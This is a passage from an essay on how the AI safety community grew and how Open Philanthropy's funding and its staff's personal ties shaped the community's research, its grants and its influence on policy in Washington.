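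Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, had done a lot to make people take advanced AI seriously. AlphaGo was part of what led him into the field. He thought governance had lagged about two years behind safety because AI researchers could see what was coming before social scientists and politicians did.

After 2022, AI progress was probably a larger cause of the community's growth than donor funding. Donors could not have persuaded 28 governments to attend a summit on AI in 2016. About 40% of the non-technical staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations founded since 2022, and many older organisations had also expanded. GovAI, for example, grew from about 30 people to 40 in 2025. The founding dates don't prove that progress mattered more, because some of the new organisations relied on the same donors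 as the old ones.

Some of the political growth had little to do with the early institutes. In November 2026, voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, often because of concerns about electricity bills and water. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names the leading members of the White House's new AI task force, which has 120 days to report on risks and standards. They include the director of national intelligence, the vice president and the defence secretary, but nobody from the institutes of 2015.

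The early work probably affected how governments responded more than whether they did. Britain would almost certainly have done something about AI after ChatGPT, but without people who had spent years on catastrophic risk, it might have concentrated on jobs, copyright and false information, and would have had more trouble finding anyone to run a testing institute. The European Union had started on its AI Act without much help from this community, and the first draft barely covered general-purpose models.

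The two causes are also hard to separate because some of the same people were behind both. Worry about advanced AI was one reason for founding OpenAI and later Anthropic, and both companies then helped speed up its development. Their products made the danger more believable to politicians and drew thousands of new applicants to fellowships that had only a few dozen places.

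## How shared funders and personal ties shaped the community

Many of the people and organisations behind this growth relied on funding from Open Philanthropy, and some of the people were friends, housemates or former colleagues of its staff. Critics have argued that these ties made the community narrow and gave one donor too much influence over American AI policy.

### Friends, housemates and former colleagues

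When Open Philanthropy added money to FLI's grant competition in 2015, it published a list of its staff's connections to the people involved. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision. Beckstead and some of the applicants were research associates at FHI. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had two proposals in the competition. MIRI also had two proposals. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, had become an analyst at GiveWell, and its director at the time, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts, including Helen Toner.

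The list's examples cover roughly ten of the nearly 300 applications. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy, where he helped assess the results of the competition he had helped to run. In that 2017 assessment, Open Philanthropy counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or organisations within effective altruism, and thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.

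The field was so small that most knowledgeable reviewers had such ties. Six of the twelve full-time researchers whom Andrew Critch listed that winter worked at MIRI. A funder who wanted one of the twelve to judge a MIRI proposal would have had to choose from the other six, any of whom might have been applying for the same money. FLI used professors from neighbouring fields as reviewers. They were more independent but had usually thought less about advanced AI.

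### Why the funder accepted the ties

In 2016 GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber". He worried that its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing its belief that AI risk was important. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined FLI's competition if non-technical staff had chosen the winners.

In another 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky explained why he would accept some of this risk. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as one that is certain to prevent 500. If a few great successes do most of the good, a funder that refuses to hear ideas from friends may miss one of those successes. Karnofsky lived with people who shared his interests, and their opinions were among those he valued most. To limit the risk, staff had to tell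 decision-makers about their ties, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without them. He still expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends supported and few outsiders found interesting.

This kind of giving makes bias hard to detect. When a funder expects most of its grants to fail, it is hard to tell whether a failed grant backed a good idea that was unlucky or a bad idea from a friend.

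The clearest case came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in Karnofsky's house. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. It had discussed the grant with other organisations and with its technical advisers, who included Amodei and Christiano. It also considered informal relationships with OpenAI's staff an advantage because they would make communication easier.

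Few funders disclose this much about their employees' private lives, but Open Philanthropy ended the practice that August. It explained in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that some disclosures had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on people's privacy, and it removed most of the old ones from its website. Staff still have to declare their ties internally. Under a later policy, Open Philanthropy can require an independent reviewer or make an employee withdraw from a grant investigation, but outsiders cannot see how often it does so.

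### Studies of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other.

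Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a student who joins a reading group on books like *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted there. In this example, the same community supplies the arguments, the career advice and the research. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how grants in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation expanded the community, whose influence kept growing after his company went bankrupt that year.

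By design, the study does not cover other communities in depth, so it is hard to tell how unusual this one is. Economists, for example, also train together, recommend one another for jobs and read the same journals. The study explains how beliefs spread, which is a separate question from whether they are true.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, used published research, news reports and forum posts to write a history of philanthropy for AI risk. They report that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. They found the field's ties to industry especially odd, and repeated a comparison with environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives. Friendships with the heads of AI companies may have helped get them to sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but may also discourage funders from supporting work that the companies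 would consider hostile.

Campos and Schiff suggest learning from Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who threatened companies' reputations while also negotiating with their employees. Their history is a useful overview but contains some errors, such as dating FHI to 2003 and *Superintelligence* to 2013. They did no interviews and called for other researchers to do some. They show that conflicts of interest were possible but do not identify a grant that went to the wrong recipient because of one.

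### The Washington fellows

Reporters began covering these ties after ChatGPT made AI a political issue. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's fellows worked for the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. One of the fellows in Congress came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

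American law lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who funded the fellows.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

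Both men pointed to similar programmes, including one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported the association's own AI fellows in Congress, so the comparison shows that the practice was common without showing that it was harmless.

Horizon's website listed where its fellows worked, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling Open Philanthropy's influence covert. Even so, someone meeting with a senator would have had little reason to know who paid the senator's aide.

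Later reports looked at the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

### Narrow recruitment

Good evidence supports the charge of narrow recruitment. FHI advertised mostly within its own circles in 2015, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the community recruits through its own forums and career advisers. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document is weaker evidence that applicants had to hold certain beliefs.

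Members of the community disagree more than their shared funders and personal ties might suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that wants to use language models to automate safety research and another that wants to stop building more powerful models until someone solves the safety problem.

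McLean's interviewees do agree that AI might cause a catastrophe. Most people who had considered the arguments and found them weak would not be working in AI safety, so McLean was unlikely to interview them. Recruiting through a community's own channels probably narrows the range of opinion on whether the danger is serious more than on how to respond.

### Dependence on one funder

After its founding grant, CSET received another $42 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, and Politico described it as almost entirely dependent on that funding. RAND, a much larger research institute, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. CSET replied that it alone decides what to study and recommend, and RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

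For years, hardly anyone besides Open Philanthropy funded AI risk work. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. Without Open Philanthropy, many of these groups would probably have been much smaller or would not have existed. But Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's budget, and that it was less comfortable with its share of funding at other AI risk groups than at OpenAI.

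Funders can influence what people write without giving orders. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential risk studies reported losing collaborators and mentors, and arguing with colleagues over whether funders would turn against their institutes. They published their criticism anyway. Their account is evidence that people feared losing funding, though not that any funder punished them.

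The field as a whole now depends less on philanthropy. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropic money around 2023, as Britain, Canada and others set up institutes. But much of the government money pays for technical research, so it does little to help a think tank that wants to criticise government policy.

### Policy that favours large AI companies

Open Philanthropy's main funders and staff had financial and personal ties to leaders of AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money with his wife, Cari Tuna, also ran the software company Asana, in which Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in 2016. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. By 2023, Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board and Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

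Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licences would entrench the leading companies because few others could meet the requirements. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones.

Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on the threshold a law sets. Suppose a licence costs $20 million and is required only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up that spends $40 million on a model doesn't need a licence, so Levine is right about small developers. But if the start-up spends $110 million to challenge the leaders, the licence adds about 18% to its costs, compared with 1% for a rival that spends $2 billion. Raji is therefore right about companies trying to catch up.

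Self-interest does not explain the funder's position well. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity. Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed licensing. Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million to The Argument, which has since published an argument that people need to be able to sue AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The grant was for journalism on economic growth and related policies.

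The ties may have affected what funders avoided more than what they funded. A reader's comment on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they did not want to lose influence with AI companies. Her claim is plausible and matches Campos and Schiff's concern. But funders might also reject such campaigns because they think the campaigns would fail, and Elmore's claim alone is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

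### Neglect of other harms

Raji feared the network would draw Congress's attention away from bias, privacy violations and other harms of existing AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared this fear and thought Congress might seriously consider AI only once before losing interest. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

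The best evidence of influence concerns RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. That October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that RAND had helped draft. The Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to RAND that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

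But the order also had sections on workers, consumers and civil rights, so attention to catastrophic risk did not crowd those subjects out. Politico named no bill on bias or privacy that had stalled because of Horizon's fellows. The critics' fear was reasonable, but they had little evidence that it had come true.

### Whether ties changed anyone's conclusions

A direct test for bias would compare how reviewers with and without ties to the applicants score the same proposals. If reviewers scored their friends' proposals much higher than unconnected reviewers did, but scored strangers' proposals about the same, that would be good evidence of bias. FLI's competition probably produced some of the necessary scores, but its reviewers were anonymous.

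In the competition, only four of the ten finalists Amodei had backed won grants, compared with about half of all finalists, so the panel did not simply defer to the funder's adviser. This is only mildly reassuring, because ten is a small number and there is no public record of how many of those applicants he knew.

Karnofsky's change of mind is the best-documented case. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that he met people worried about AI in 2007 but remained unconvinced for years. In 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI. He had assumed that experts had good objections to its arguments, but changed his mind after he talked to people in the field, found the replies to *Superintelligence* weak and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference. He called his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor.

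His years of scepticism show that knowing these people was not enough to persuade him. But he changed his mind as he spent more time with them, and people can't reliably judge their own bias. He also decided to give less weight to a lack of expert support and more to arguments that attracted attention within effective altruism. That was reasonable if no real experts on advanced AI existed, but it made his views harder for outsiders to correct.

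The equivalent test for policy would be to compare what researchers recommended before and after they received money. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND when it received its 2023 grants, had worked at FHI long before, so the grants can hardly have caused his concern about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy probably had more effect by funding people who already agreed with it than by changing anyone's mind. Even so, its choice of whom to fund affects which experts officials hear from.

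Nobody appears to have published either comparison. Since August 2017, outsiders have not had the list of personal ties they would need to make the first.
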